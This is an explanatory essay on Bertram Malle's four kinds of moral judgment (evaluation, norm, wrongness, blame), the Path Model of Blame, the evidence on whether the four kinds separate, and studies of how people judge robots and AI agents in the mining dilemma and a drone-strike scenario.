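# Bertram Malle's four kinds of moral judgment and what they mean for robots and AI

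## The four kinds of moral judgment

Psychologists use the term "moral judgment" for people's verdicts about conduct, such as that a theft was wrong, a white lie is permissible, or a driver deserves blame for a crash. In *Moral Judgments*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2021) argued that the term covers four different things: evaluations of events as good or bad, norm judgments about what others may or must do, wrongness judgments that something already done was morally wrong, and blame judgments about how much blame someone deserves for it. Malle set out to show that these differ in what they are about, what information they require, how fast people make them and what people use them for.

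Malle trained in psychology, philosophy and linguistics, and has been a professor at Brown University since 2008. In 2014 he published a theory of blame with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, and much of the later scheme is based on it. That same year he began publishing on moral competence in robots with the roboticist Matthias Scheutz. Their collaboration has spanned many papers and several grants. But the 2021 article is about people judging people, and it mentions machines once, in a passage on blame and justification.

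Malle wrote the article because researchers were using different questions to measure moral judgment. Some asked participants how bad a behaviour was, while others asked whether it was "permissible" or "appropriate", how wrong it was, or how much blame the agent deserved. All of them reported the answers as findings about moral judgment. Malle lists more than a dozen such wordings. The wording also tended to vary with the type of story. Researchers who used moral dilemmas asked about permissibility, those who studied disgusting or "impure" acts asked about wrongness, and those who studied harm and injustice mostly asked about blame and punishment. So when two studies disagree, it is hard to know whether the stories or the questions caused the difference. Some scholars had noticed this and treated it as a problem of method. Malle considered it a problem of theory too, since a finding about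 permissibility need not hold for blame.

Malle left out praise and other positive judgments, judgments about values, and "responsibility", a word that psychologists used heavily from the 1970s to the 1990s. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, had already dropped it as "hopelessly equivocal", because researchers had used it to mean causing something, having a duty, acting intentionally and deserving blame. Someone who breaks a rule for an excellent reason is responsible for breaking it but may deserve no blame, and a single rating of responsibility cannot capture both facts.

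### What each kind is

All four kinds presuppose norms, a norm being a community's shared standard for what people must, may or must not do.

An **evaluation** is a judgment that something is good or bad. People can evaluate almost anything, such as a sound, a broken leg or an unfunny joke, with very little information. Someone who sees a man shove another to the ground will register it as bad almost at once, and may reconsider on learning that the shove got the other man out of danger. Malle thinks such quick reactions help people keep track of violations and prompt them to look for more information. He concedes that the earliest reactions may not be specifically moral, or may not even be judgments. They also don't have to be emotional, since people seem able to say that something is bad faster than they can say what they feel about it.

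A **norm judgment** is a judgment that an action is permitted, required or forbidden. These judgments became famous in psychology through the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway train from five people towards one. Researchers nearly always ask about the action before the bystander has taken it. Telling people that an action is forbidden makes sense only if they can still choose whether to do it, so norm judgments typically concern future intentional actions. People use them to teach, to persuade and to affirm rules. They are mostly yes-or-no judgments, whereas judgments of badness come in degrees. In deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, "permitted" means "not forbidden", but survey respondents do not treat the two as equivalent, and Malle says the everyday meaning of these words still needs study.

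A **wrongness judgment** is a judgment that a past intentional action violated a moral norm without justification, meaning a reason for acting that the community accepts as excusing or reducing the fault. Breaking one's own leg is bad, but breaking someone else's leg on purpose is morally wrong. A father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot has done nothing wrong, because he has a good reason. People use wrongness judgments to declare that a violation has happened, and perhaps to reject a weak excuse ("It's still wrong!").

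Intentionality has more support than justification as a condition in that definition. Malle took a random sample of 100 uses of the phrase "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, and only one referred to an arguably unintentional behaviour. He writes that wrongness judgments appear to be sensitive to justification, but he had no direct evidence. In 2014 he and his co-authors had left open whether people would call a killing in self-defence wrong.

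A **blame judgment** is a judgment of how much criticism an agent deserves for an intentional or unintentional violation. It is about the agent, whereas a wrongness judgment is about the action. It also draws on more information than the other three kinds, including preventability, or whether the agent could and should have prevented an unintended bad outcome. When people voice blame, they criticise the offender and try to change the offender's future behaviour.

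Malle's own summary of the four kinds runs roughly as follows.

| Kind | Typical object | Main information | Estimated speed | Main social use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anything | Behaviour, outcome | 300–600 ms | Tracking violations, starting a search for information |
| Norm judgment | Intentional action not yet performed | The action | Unknown | Teaching, persuading, affirming norms |
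| Wrongness judgment | Intentional action already performed | The action, mental states | 800 ms | Declaring a violation, reminding people of the norm |
| Blame judgment | A person's intentional action, or unintentional behaviour plus its outcome | Outcome, causality, intentionality, mental states, preventability | 1,600 ms | If public, moral criticism and regulation of future behaviour |

The speeds are not directly comparable because they come from quite different measurements. The 300–600 milliseconds for evaluations is the time to the earliest electrical responses in the brain. The 800 milliseconds for wrongness is the time limit Daryl Cameron and colleagues set when they had people decide whether words named morally wrong actions. People took 555 milliseconds on average and made errors on roughly one word in ten. When they answered in under 500 milliseconds, they got nearly a third wrong.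 The 1,600 milliseconds for blame is how long participants in studies by Malle's group took to answer. But people also need about 1,600 milliseconds to consciously judge how *bad* something is, so these figures show no gap between conscious judgments of the simplest kind and the most complex. Malle himself says that parts of the summary are speculative and that research on the social uses is scant.

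### The route to blame

The 2014 theory is mainly an account of how people gather the information that blame requires. Malle and colleagues called it the Path Model of Blame, and it has four steps:

1. A person notices an event that violates a norm.
2. The person asks whether an agent caused it. If nobody did, there may be anger or sadness, but there is no one to blame.
3. If an agent did cause it, the person asks whether the agent did so intentionally.
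4. If the answer is yes, the person considers the agent's reasons and whether they justify the action. If the answer is no, the person considers preventability.

In earlier theories, intention only increases blame. The Path Model adds a fork after step 3, where intention also determines which question people consider next. If the act was intentional, a wish to serve a greater good or a belief that one is under attack reduces blame, and selfish or vengeful motives increase it. If it was unintentional, people consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the outcome, given their role or relationship to the victim, and whether they had the capacity to foresee it and physically stop it. People usually settle obligation first because it takes less investigation. Everyone knows that drivers must not hit pedestrians, but finding out what a particular driver could see takes work. If the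 agent had both the obligation and the capacity, blame can be substantial even for a pure accident.

People don't go through every step every time. A listener who hears "He forgot his wife's birthday" already knows that the lapse was unintentional and that he had a duty to remember. When people hear about a school shooting, they know the answers to all the questions at once. The order of the steps matters when information is missing. To test it, Guglielmo and Malle gave people sparse descriptions of bad events and let them ask whatever they liked. People asked first about the cause, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. When the event was unintentional, they often asked whether it was preventable, but they also asked about background details and who else might have been involved. In another version, the experimenters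 offered pieces of information, and participants showed the same preferences even when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse each one.

Monroe and Malle tested this fork. They told participants, for example, that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident, and asked for a blame judgment. They then gave participants another fact. People took longer to revise their judgment when the fact gave Eric's reason, and so implied that he had meant to do it, than when it concerned whether he could have prevented the break. Malle's interpretation is that they had to go back and change paths. Surprise does not seem to explain the delay, because the delay persisted in a follow-up study where such switches were far more common than the alternative.

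Not everyone accepts this picture of people as orderly investigators. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposed that a spontaneous first evaluation leads people to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. Malle replies that the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Experimenters vary how terrible the outcome was or how unpleasant the person is, but these details also change what participants infer about the person's intentions, which would raise blame without any bias in how they review the evidence. The reply is fair, but the experiments on question order do not refute Alicke either, because someone who had already decided to blame could ask for the same facts in the same order and interpret them all unfavourably. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, objects instead that blame may be a repeated, two-way process in which people keep reasoning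 about causes and about what might have happened. The Path Model's shortcuts loosen the order of the steps but do not reverse it, so evidence that blame regularly changes people's minds about who caused what would count against the model.

People who blame someone are also expected to give reasons. Malle and colleagues point out that a speaker can acceptably say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but hardly "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." In *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, Malle, Guglielmo, Voiklis and colleagues (2022) attribute this expectation to the harm that blaming can do to the critic, the offender and the community. Because of that risk, communities expect anyone who blames to produce evidence, and they expect exactly the kinds of evidence that the Path Model lists.

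Malle applied this difference to the dispute over "moral dumbfounding", the claim by Jonathan Haidt and others that people often cannot justify their moral judgments. The studies behind the claim asked about wrongness. People can do little more to support a wrongness judgment than name the norm ("because it's incest"), and the dumbfounding researchers did not accept that as a reason. Even so, in a later replication only 32% of the participants who called a scenario wrong gave a dumbfounded answer. Participants in other studies could easily explain whom they blamed and why.

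### A tenfold overdose

The definitions are easier to tell apart when applied to a single case (not one of Malle's). Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug, and the patient nearly dies. In one version she does it on purpose, and in the other she misreads the label.

The evaluation is the same in both cases. A patient nearly died, which is bad, and it would be just as bad if an infusion pump had failed with no nurse in the room.

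A norm judgment can be made in the minutes before the nurse gives the dose. A colleague who sees her filling the syringe and guesses her intention can tell her that she must not give it. Norm judgments are harder to apply to the misreading. Forbidding it would do little good, since nobody chooses to misread a label, but a hospital can require nurses to check the label against the chart. Malle makes a similar point about experiments in which people rate accidents as permissible or forbidden. It is unclear what a forbidden accident would be, and he suspects that participants either judge the action that came before the accident or treat the question as one about blame.

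"Morally wrong" fits the deliberate overdose because the nurse meant to give it, it violated a norm against harming patients, and she had no reason that other people would accept. The term would not fit if, for example, the doctor had just telephoned to say that the patient would die without the larger dose. In the misreading version, people might well say she gave "the wrong dose", but there "wrong" only means incorrect. Calling what she did *morally* wrong suggests that she meant to do it, or at least that she knowingly skipped the check, in which case skipping the check is the wrong act.

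Blame fits both versions, but people will consider different things in each. For the deliberate overdose, they will want to know why she did it, and a nurse who hoped to inherit will get more blame than one with a misguided wish to end the patient's pain. For the misreading, they will consider preventability, meaning whether she had an obligation to prevent the error and whether she could have. She had the obligation, since checking doses is part of her job. She deserves a good deal of blame if the label was clear and the ward quiet, and less if two drugs came in nearly identical vials and she was at the end of a double shift. If the pharmacy had put the wrong label on the vial, she could not have known, and people will look for someone to blame in the pharmacy.

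### In what sense the kinds form a hierarchy

Malle tentatively suggests that the kinds form a hierarchy, with the more complex kinds building on the simpler, faster ones. A wrongness judgment combines an evaluation with a norm judgment and applies them to an intentional action. A blame judgment draws on all of these and adds a full assessment of justification and preventability. Malle also wonders, as a hypothesis for others to test, whether children acquire the kinds in this order. They would make evaluations very early, judge wrongness once they had learned some norms, and assign blame for accidents after that.

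Malle adds, however, that norm judgments have no fixed place in the sequence. People are very often reacting to a norm violation, which they can recognize only if the relevant norm is already active in their minds. In these cases, the norm judgment has in effect been there from the start. Anyone who hears about the overdose and thinks "what a terrible mistake" has already assumed something about the dose the nurse should have given.

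The nurse's misreading of the label raises a second difficulty, which Malle does not address. If unintentional violations are not morally wrong, then blame for them cannot build on a judgment that someone acted wrongly. People go straight from judging that the event was bad and should not have happened to asking who could have prevented it. The hierarchy therefore works better as a claim about the information each judgment uses than as a sequence of judgments people make. Blame uses nearly all the information that the simpler judgments use, and more.

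### "Almost moral judgments", and the 2025 handbook

The list does not include two familiar reactions to the overdose, "She's a careless person" and "She should lose her licence." Malle discusses character and punishment separately, under the heading "almost moral judgments".

A character judgment treats an event as evidence of something lasting about the person, rather than assessing the event itself. It is a kind of personality judgment, relatively slow and prone to conclude too much from thin evidence. It can also differ from a judgment of the act. In one study, participants thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, but thought the second act revealed more about the person's bad or abnormal character. Malle expects character judgments to matter most among strangers and acquaintances, because people already know what their friends and relatives are like.

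Malle considers punishments to be sanctions, which rest on moral judgments but are not moral judgments themselves. Psychologists have measured punishment in ways that range from recommending a jail term to mixing hot chilli powder into someone's drink. Several studies found that the punishment people recommend depends on how much blame they assign. People also seem less keen on punishing than on expressing disapproval. In economic games, players who can send a note to someone who treated them unfairly take less money away from that person.

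The case for leaving out punishment looks stronger than the case for leaving out character. Punishing is something people do or recommend doing, but judging someone's character is still a judgment made in light of moral norms. *Modern Moral Psychology* (Malle and Robbins, 2025), the opening chapter of a handbook Malle edited with the philosopher Philip Robbins, keeps all four kinds and adds character judgments as a fifth. These fit the chapter's definition of moral judgment, in which people appraise an event, a behaviour or a person in light of moral norms. The chapter also keeps the proviso that norms may already be active, and the hierarchy, with evaluations as the simplest and fastest, wrongness judgments next, and blame and character judgments as the most complex. Its definition of wrongness judgments is slightly looser. In 2021 the definition included intention, but now calling a behaviour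 morally wrong marks it as a transgression "especially when it is seen as intentional".

Malle places punishment under "moral sanctions", separate from the four kinds of moral judgment. He explains the distinction in his chapter in the *Behavior* part of the handbook (Malle and Robbins, 2025). Blame can be a private judgment or a spoken criticism, and a critic who turns out to be mistaken can take it back. Punishment is always an observable act, and the harm it does can rarely be undone. Malle grants that blame and punishment are not categorically distinct.

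Malle's classification also changed between 2014 and 2021. In their 2014 theory of blame, Malle and colleagues distinguished only three types of moral judgment: setting and affirming norms, evaluating events, and evaluating agents. "Bad", "wrong" and "impermissible" all belonged to the second type. The 2021 scheme split that type up, separating evaluations, norm judgments and wrongness judgments. Both schemes keep blame separate from these judgments. Other psychologists still classify moral judgments differently. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, lists punishment and praise as types of moral judgment, along with wrongness, blame and character.

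## Whether the four kinds are really distinct

If two kinds of judgment are distinct, some change to a story should shift one without shifting the other. Psychologists call this a dissociation. A difference in average ratings is weaker evidence, because people may use one word more sparingly than another. Malle offers dissociations between several of the four kinds, but the evidence for them is uneven and in places differs from his summary.

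### Badness and wrongness

Malle relies on a 2012 study by Linke to separate badness from wrongness. Linke asked people about a hypothetical theft of clothes worth $1,000, in which the thief was the participant's mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's closeness to the participant affected ratings of how bad the theft was, but not ratings of how morally wrong it was. Malle suggests that wrongness judgments are about a type of action, whoever performs it, while badness judgments also reflect feelings, including warmth towards one's own family.

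Later studies make this hard to rely on. Kupfer cites work from 2020 and 2021 in which people judged the same misdeed less *wrong* when a friend or relative committed it than when a stranger did. Badness and wrongness are still different concepts, since a broken leg is bad but not wrong. It is less clear that people's ratings of the two differ for the same intentional act.

Evaluations are easier to separate from blame and norm judgments. Guglielmo and Malle found that blame rises steadily as an agent goes from thinking about a violation to wanting it to intending it, beyond what people's general evaluations explain. Norm judgments differ from evaluations at least in ordinary English. In the corpus Malle used, "bad" appears 216 times as often in phrases of degree, such as "pretty bad", as in yes-or-no uses. For "permissible" and similar words, that ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5.

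### Wrongness and blame

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied what an agent wanted, what the agent believed and what happened. In one of his stories, retold by Guglielmo (2015) in *Moral judgment as information processing*, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differ in whether she wants to burn her partner, whether she expects the welding to do so, and whether her partner is burned. Participants' wrongness ratings depended on Jenny's wishes and beliefs and hardly at all on whether her partner was burned. Their blame ratings also depended on her wishes and beliefs, but were higher when her partner was burned. In another experiment, people blamed an agent more when the agent caused a harm than when someone else caused the same harm.

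Malle explains this in two ways. First, people ask how wrong an action was but how much blame a person deserves, and a question about a person prompts them to consider what that person brought about. The phrase "how wrong was what happened" never occurs in his billion-word corpus. Second, blame has to encourage people to prevent accidents, so it must respond to outcomes that nobody intended.

Malle cites a second study for the same pattern, but it supports him less than he suggests. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) found that bad outcomes affected judgments of wrongness and punishment to different degrees, but Malle does not count punishment as a moral judgment. They then had Italian volunteers rate blame and acceptability in 36 stories, using acceptability because Italian has no direct translation of "wrongness". They found no significant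 difference in how much the outcome affected the two ratings (p = 0.32). A difference appeared only in the brain scans. For accidental harms, regions that respond to other people's pain were more active while the volunteers judged blame than while they judged acceptability.

In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) tested ideas from Malle and Cushman, registering their predictions in advance. They analysed the answers of 144 French psychology students, who each judged 60 stories, some for wrongness and some for blame. On a scale from 0 to 6, a harmful outcome raised blame by 0.83 points and wrongness by 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance. Intent had a far larger effect, about the same for both judgments. Only the agent's causal role affected blame significantly more than wrongness (0.98 points against 0.82), and that difference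 was barely significant.

The researchers also tracked the students' mouse movements. When an agent had caused harm by accident, the cursor was heading towards harsher answers for blame than for wrongness midway through the movement, but the gap had closed by the time the students clicked. Malle has warned that people who answer both questions may merge them, and Gaboriaud and colleagues could not rule this out. Cushman avoided the problem by asking different people different questions, but he used far fewer stories.

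Some of the apparent effect of outcomes may come from perceived negligence. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) compared stories in which the same behaviour led to harm or, by luck, did not. When different people judged the two versions, harm made every kind of judgment harsher, mostly because participants thought the unlucky agent had been more negligent. When the same people judged both, only punishment still clearly depended on the outcome. Nobes (2023) also found that perceived negligence substantially affected judgments of punishment, blame and wrongness, and that the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment.

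Malle would expect negligence to affect blame, since it is close to what he calls preventability. Its effect on wrongness is harder for him to explain, because he reserves wrongness for intentional acts. He can reply that participants who get an ill-fitting question answer a different one. He applies this reply to a study by Margoni and colleagues, in which older adults gave harsher wrongness ratings than younger adults. Half of the "actions" were accidents, and beliefs about negligence explained most of the age difference, so Malle suspects that participants were judging blame instead. He may be right about that study, but if every failure to separate two judgments can be explained this way, no result could count against the taxonomy. The reply needs independent evidence that participants substituted one judgment for another, such as the reasons they give for their answers.

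Kupfer's 2026 review keeps Cushman's division, in which judgments of wrongness depend mainly on mental states, while blame and punishment also depend on outcomes. It adds evidence that children begin to treat accidents as less "naughty" than deliberate harm at four or five, but still base punishment on outcomes until about seven. Three-year-olds often assign equal blame for accidental and deliberate harm. This is hard to reconcile with Malle's guess that blame for accidents develops last, unless the early "blame" is only an evaluation of the outcome.

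The review's main argument is that people consider mental states when doing so is worth the effort. People distracted by another task judge accidents more harshly, even though they still recognize them as accidents. In one comparison, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did. The information Malle lists for each kind of judgment may therefore be what some people typically use in some circumstances, rather than what the judgment always requires.

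### Permissibility and wrongness

Cushman's results support a distinction between wrongness and blame, but they count against one between wrongness and permissibility. In *Crime and punishment*, judgments of wrongness and permissibility both depended mainly on the agent's mental states. Malle's main evidence for separating the two comes from his group's 2015 work on the mining dilemma, in which a repairman can divert a train so that it kills one miner instead of four. Before hearing what the repairman did, 65% of participants said that switching the train was permissible and 35% said it was not. Of the other participants, who were told that he had switched it, 49% called this morally wrong. Malle argues that if "morally wrong" simply meant "impermissible", that figure should also have been about 35%.

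The comparison is statistically weak. The two figures come from separate experiments with about 160 people each, and the researchers split each sample into smaller groups, some judging a human and others a robot. If the groups were equal in size, no more than 80 people judged the human's choice in advance, and no more than 40 judged a human who had switched. With samples that small, a gap of 14 points or more would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the two terms meant the same thing.

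The gap also disappears when the answers about humans and robots are pooled. Of all participants, 29% called switching impermissible and 30% called it wrong, so they were not more willing overall to call it "morally wrong" than impermissible. An opposite difference for the robot must have offset the difference for the human. That could be noise, or it could mean that the two questions measure different things about the two agents.

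The design is also a problem, because the experiments changed both the wording and the timing of the question. People may judge someone more harshly once they learn that he has killed a miner, however the question is worded. Malle could say that timing is part of the distinction, since norm judgments are typically about future acts and wrongness judgments about past ones. But then "you must not do that" and "it was wrong of you to do that" might be the same judgment made at different times.

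The reasons participants gave support Malle's distinction more strongly. John Voiklis and colleagues (2016) analysed explanations from the same data and found that people mostly defended permissibility judgments by pointing to good or bad consequences. When explaining wrongness judgments, they referred less to consequences and more to norms and the agent's mental states. But the difference in timing may have contributed here too.

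Other researchers have found much smaller differences. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people 15 stories and asked how far they agreed that each act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of these words. On a nine-point scale, the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Wording accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that studies with different wordings can legitimately be compared. They found no effect of wording in their stories about moral luck, where ratings for "blameworthy" should have differed from the others if blame responds more to outcomes. Still, they advised against treating "wrong" and "blameworthy" as interchangeable, because the order of the trolley stories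 affected the two differently.

Malle also counts *It's not right but it's permitted* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2017) as evidence against separability, but its results support him more than he says. The researchers gave 660 people dilemmas in which someone could do a smaller wrong to prevent a larger harm, and told them either that the act was legal, that it carried four years in jail, or nothing about the law. Malle reports that "should" ratings did not differ from the others, but participants were harsher when asked what the agent *should* do. Illegality made all the ratings harsher, and its effect on "impermissible" was nearly twice as large as on any other term. That makes sense if "permissible" is partly a question about what the rules allow. However, the extra effect was not significant when the researchers analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant. They also cite Cushman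 in support but reverse his findings, saying that outcomes drive judgments of wrongness and mental states drive blame.

In Kneer and Machery's study, luck had similar, modest effects on ratings of permissibility, wrongness and blame, though the effect on permissibility was somewhat smaller. Malle thinks a real difference may have gone undetected in all three studies. Participants judged actions already performed, and English speakers use "wrong" more often than "permissible" for such actions, so participants may have interpreted the two words the same way. They also answered on rating scales, although the matter is usually yes-or-no. Both points are plausible, but Malle acknowledges that they are speculation until someone systematically varies the timing and the answer format.

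Four experiments with 1,438 people, summarised on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, give better evidence for a boundary. Participants judged some behaviours to be both morally wrong and permissible. Their views about individual rights predicted what they called permissible but not what they called wrong, which was predicted by their views of the agent's character. To take an example that is not from the experiments, a man who refuses to lend his ladder to a neighbour who has often helped him is within his rights, but people may still think he is acting wrongly. The two judgments therefore differ, though not quite in the way Malle describes, since he keeps character out of wrongness judgments.

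### Speed

Malle's ordering by speed adds little to the case for four distinct kinds, because the figures come from very different measurements and people take as long to consciously judge something bad as they do to blame someone. Even evaluations can take up to a second when researchers time them by facial muscle activity instead of brain activity.

The figure for wrongness has a further weakness, because participants in Cameron's study sorted words rather than judging events. A word like "murder" already implies that someone acted intentionally and violated a norm, so participants had little left to work out. By comparison, people in one of Malle's blame studies needed 2.5 seconds to revise their judgment after learning a new fact. The differences may reflect the task more than the kind of judgment, and a fair test would use the same events and the same form of answer for all four kinds.

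### Whether blame comes first

Alicke's theory challenges the order of the judgments more than their definitions. If people often blame first and then adjust their view of the facts to fit, blame is not the last and most careful judgment in the series. In one of Alicke's studies, participants judged a speeding driver who caused an accident. They thought he was more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

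Malle's reply about inferences covers this case too, since people can infer something about the driver's mind from the cocaine. He adds that outcomes tend to have weak effects on judgment, and that people update their blame when they learn new facts, with no sign that their first answer holds them back. Some statistical analyses suggest that blame shapes people's views of what caused an event, but he finds the overall pattern inconclusive. To settle this, researchers would have to measure the first reaction separately from blame and then track how each later inference develops.

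Kupfer raises a different objection to Alicke. If a bad outcome makes people want to condemn, it should also make their wrongness judgments harsher, and Cushman found that it hardly does. The objection depends on that finding, however, and outcomes affected both judgments in the study by Gaboriaud and colleagues. Monroe and Malle himself also found evidence of bias. When strong political partisans in the US learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason, they reduced their blame less if the offender was from the other side.

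The two theories are closer than they first appear. Malle accepts that an early evaluation helps set a starting level of blame and that people can interpret later evidence in self-serving ways. But he is more optimistic about how far that evidence corrects the starting level, partly because people who blame someone aloud may have to justify it.

### Intuition and dumbfounding

In 2001 Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments come from intuitions, which arise quickly and without effort. Malle asks which of the four kinds these intuitions are. Evaluations are fast enough, but they carry too little information to account for the rest of moral judgment. Some prohibitions may be intuitive, but many requirements, such as waiting in line, go against what people feel like doing. A wrongness judgment involves recognising a norm, an intention and a violation. Blame requires still more, including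 much of the reasoning that Haidt wanted intuition to replace.

This argument assumes that a judgment which uses a lot of information cannot be intuitive. That is doubtful, since Malle himself says people can assign blame in under two seconds. He avoids this problem with his other suggestion, that researchers could stop looking for a separate thing called an intuition and instead ask which judgments are fast, automatic or hard to explain, and under what conditions.

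The dispute over moral dumbfounding is about moral judgments that people find hard to explain. One objection to the original studies is Malle's point that they asked only about wrongness. Another is that Haidt's interviewers were instructed to undermine whatever reason a participant gave, and that they rejected answers about harm because the stories were meant to be harmless. Later researchers found that many participants did not believe the stories were harmless. The more harm people thought an act such as incest between siblings might do, the more wrong they judged it, and drawing attention to possible harm made their judgments harsher.

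In one of the studies Malle cites to show that people can easily explain blame, participants only had to think aloud, which is much easier than answering an interviewer who challenges every reason. To show that blame is less prone to dumbfounding than wrongness, researchers would have to use the same interview for both.

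## Which judgments people apply to robots and AI

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, argued that a norm judgment, such as telling a robot what it must not do, presupposes only that the robot can follow norms. Because norms are a kind of rule, they thought this ability was within reach of the robots then emerging. Blame presupposes more, since people who blame a robot for an accident assume that it could have prevented the accident, and those who blame it for an intentional violation assume that it can weigh conflicting reasons and choose for itself. The researchers thought that robots had elements of these capacities but not the full set, so they expected people to make norm judgments about robots more readily than blame judgments.

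This argument does not cover evaluations or wrongness judgments, but Malle's definitions suggest how they would fit. People can make an evaluation without assuming anything about the robot, but when they call a robot's choice morally wrong, they are already treating the robot as something that acts on purpose.

### People who refuse to judge a machine

Some participants in these experiments refuse to treat a machine as a proper target of moral judgment, which Malle's group calls moral disqualification. They write that a robot has no moral compass, or that it only follows its program and the programmers deserve the blame. The researchers identify these refusals indirectly. They ask participants to explain their judgments, search the explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" or "merely programmed", and check the results by hand.

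The share of participants who disqualify the machine varies widely between studies. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three American studies of a robot in the mining dilemma, in which an average of 32% of participants disqualified the robot. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) used a story about a missile strike, and 29% disqualified an AI program while 51% disqualified a drone. The drone had an AI decision system on board, so a fairly small change in the description moved the rate by more than 20 points. Komatsu and colleagues found a rate of 16% in Japan.

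As predicted, participants disqualified the robot more often when explaining blame judgments than when explaining norm judgments. The rates were 15% and 7% in the first Japanese experiment, and 18% and 5% in a second experiment with Japanese and American participants. Some of the difference may arise because the blame question always came second and, unlike the norm question, prompts people to name someone else who is at fault.

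Malle's group leaves these participants out of its main analyses. In the strike study, most of them had given the machine little or no blame, so leaving them out raises the machine's average blame rating. It also removes people who are sceptical about machines from the groups that judged a machine but not from the group that judged a human, so the groups no longer differ only in which story they read. The published averages for machines therefore describe the judgments of people who accept that a machine can be judged.

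### The mining dilemma

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, some participants read about a repairman at the railway switch, and others read about "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in the same position.

| Judgment | Repairman | Robot |
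|---|---|---|
| Norm: switching the train is permissible | 65% | 78% |
| Wrongness: switching was morally wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Wrongness: not switching was morally wrong | 15% | 30% |
| Blame for switching (average rating) | 60 | 40 |
| Blame for not switching (average rating) | 12 | 29 |

All the rows show the same pattern. People were more willing to let the robot than the man sacrifice one miner to save four, and they judged the robot more harshly if it did not. Malle's group calls this kind of difference a human-robot asymmetry. In their 2015 paper, they explained it as the result of people applying different norms to robots.

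But the norm judgments are the weakest part of the table. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from 127 of the participants, they found that 73.5% thought switching permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The 36-point gap in wrongness judgments of switching would rarely arise by chance, even with no more than about 40 people in each group, though the 15-point gap for not switching could. On Malle's account, wrongness and blame depend on more than the norm, so a difference in either does not by itself show that the norms differ.

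Komatsu and colleagues summarise later replications by Scheutz and Malle, with more than 3,000 American participants, in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable. The asymmetry in blame remained but was small, averaging a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), and it appeared only when the agent did not intervene. The 20-point difference in blame for switching, the larger of the two blame differences in 2015, did not replicate.

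In 2016, Malle and Scheutz described the asymmetry as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action, and humans the other way round. Most of the figures don't support a claim that strong. In 2015, people blamed the robot more for switching than for not switching (40 against 29), as they did the man, and Komatsu and colleagues found the same order in both their experiments. The recurring finding is that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act.

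In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) independently tested the norm judgments with a much larger sample. They gave the mining dilemma to 1,002 American adults and preregistered their main analyses. The share who said that switching was permissible was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot. With roughly 250 people per version, they would probably have detected a gap as large as the 13 points in the 2015 table. Slightly more people said that the robot *should* switch (78.7%) than said the repairman should (73.1%), but the difference was not significant. They did not ask about wrongness or blame, so their study supports "same norms" but does not test the asymmetry in blame.

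### The drone strike

Malle's group reached the same view of norms in the 2019 strike study, based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Two suicide bombers are about to leave a compound and will probably kill dozens of civilians. A missile strike would stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved it, but it has an 80% chance of killing a child playing outside. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program decides whether to launch or cancel the strike.

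In the first of three studies, 720 participants learned what the agent had decided, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated how much blame the agent deserved from 0 to 100. Among those who did not disqualify the machines, more thought the pilot was wrong to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%), while more thought the machines were wrong to launch (28%) than to cancel (20%). The pilot also got more blame than the machines for cancelling (d = 0.28) and a little less for launching (d = 0.16).

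The second and third studies, with 549 and 556 participants, added a norm judgment by asking people, before they learned the decision, what the agent should do. Most said the agent should launch (83% for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone). The second study again found the asymmetry in blame between the pilot and the AI, at about the same size (d = 0.26).

Malle and colleagues concluded that people demand the same actions of humans and machines but blame them differently. They also rejected a popular explanation of the earlier results, that people want machines to be "utilitarian" and sacrifice one person for the greater good. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a related proposal, based on more than 80 experiments, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. That would fit the mining dilemma, where the robot got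 more blame for letting four people die. It fits the strike less well, because cancelling exposed dozens of people to a bomb and people still blamed the machines less than the pilot for it.

The case for "same norms" is incomplete, however, because the question measured what people thought the agent should do but not how much it mattered to them that the agent did it. Someone could say that both the pilot and the AI should launch, yet consider this a solemn duty for the pilot and merely the better option for the AI. Blame depends partly on how important the violated norm is, so people could blame the pilot and the AI differently even if the same percentage said each should launch.

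### Why people excuse one and not the other

Malle attributes this to justifications that people grant humans but not machines. A pilot works under orders, so if he launches, he is carrying out an approved plan, which partly excuses the risk to the child. If he cancels, he goes against his superiors, which makes cancelling harder to justify. People may see an AI as less embedded in the command structure, so its orders neither excuse launching nor make cancelling harder to justify.

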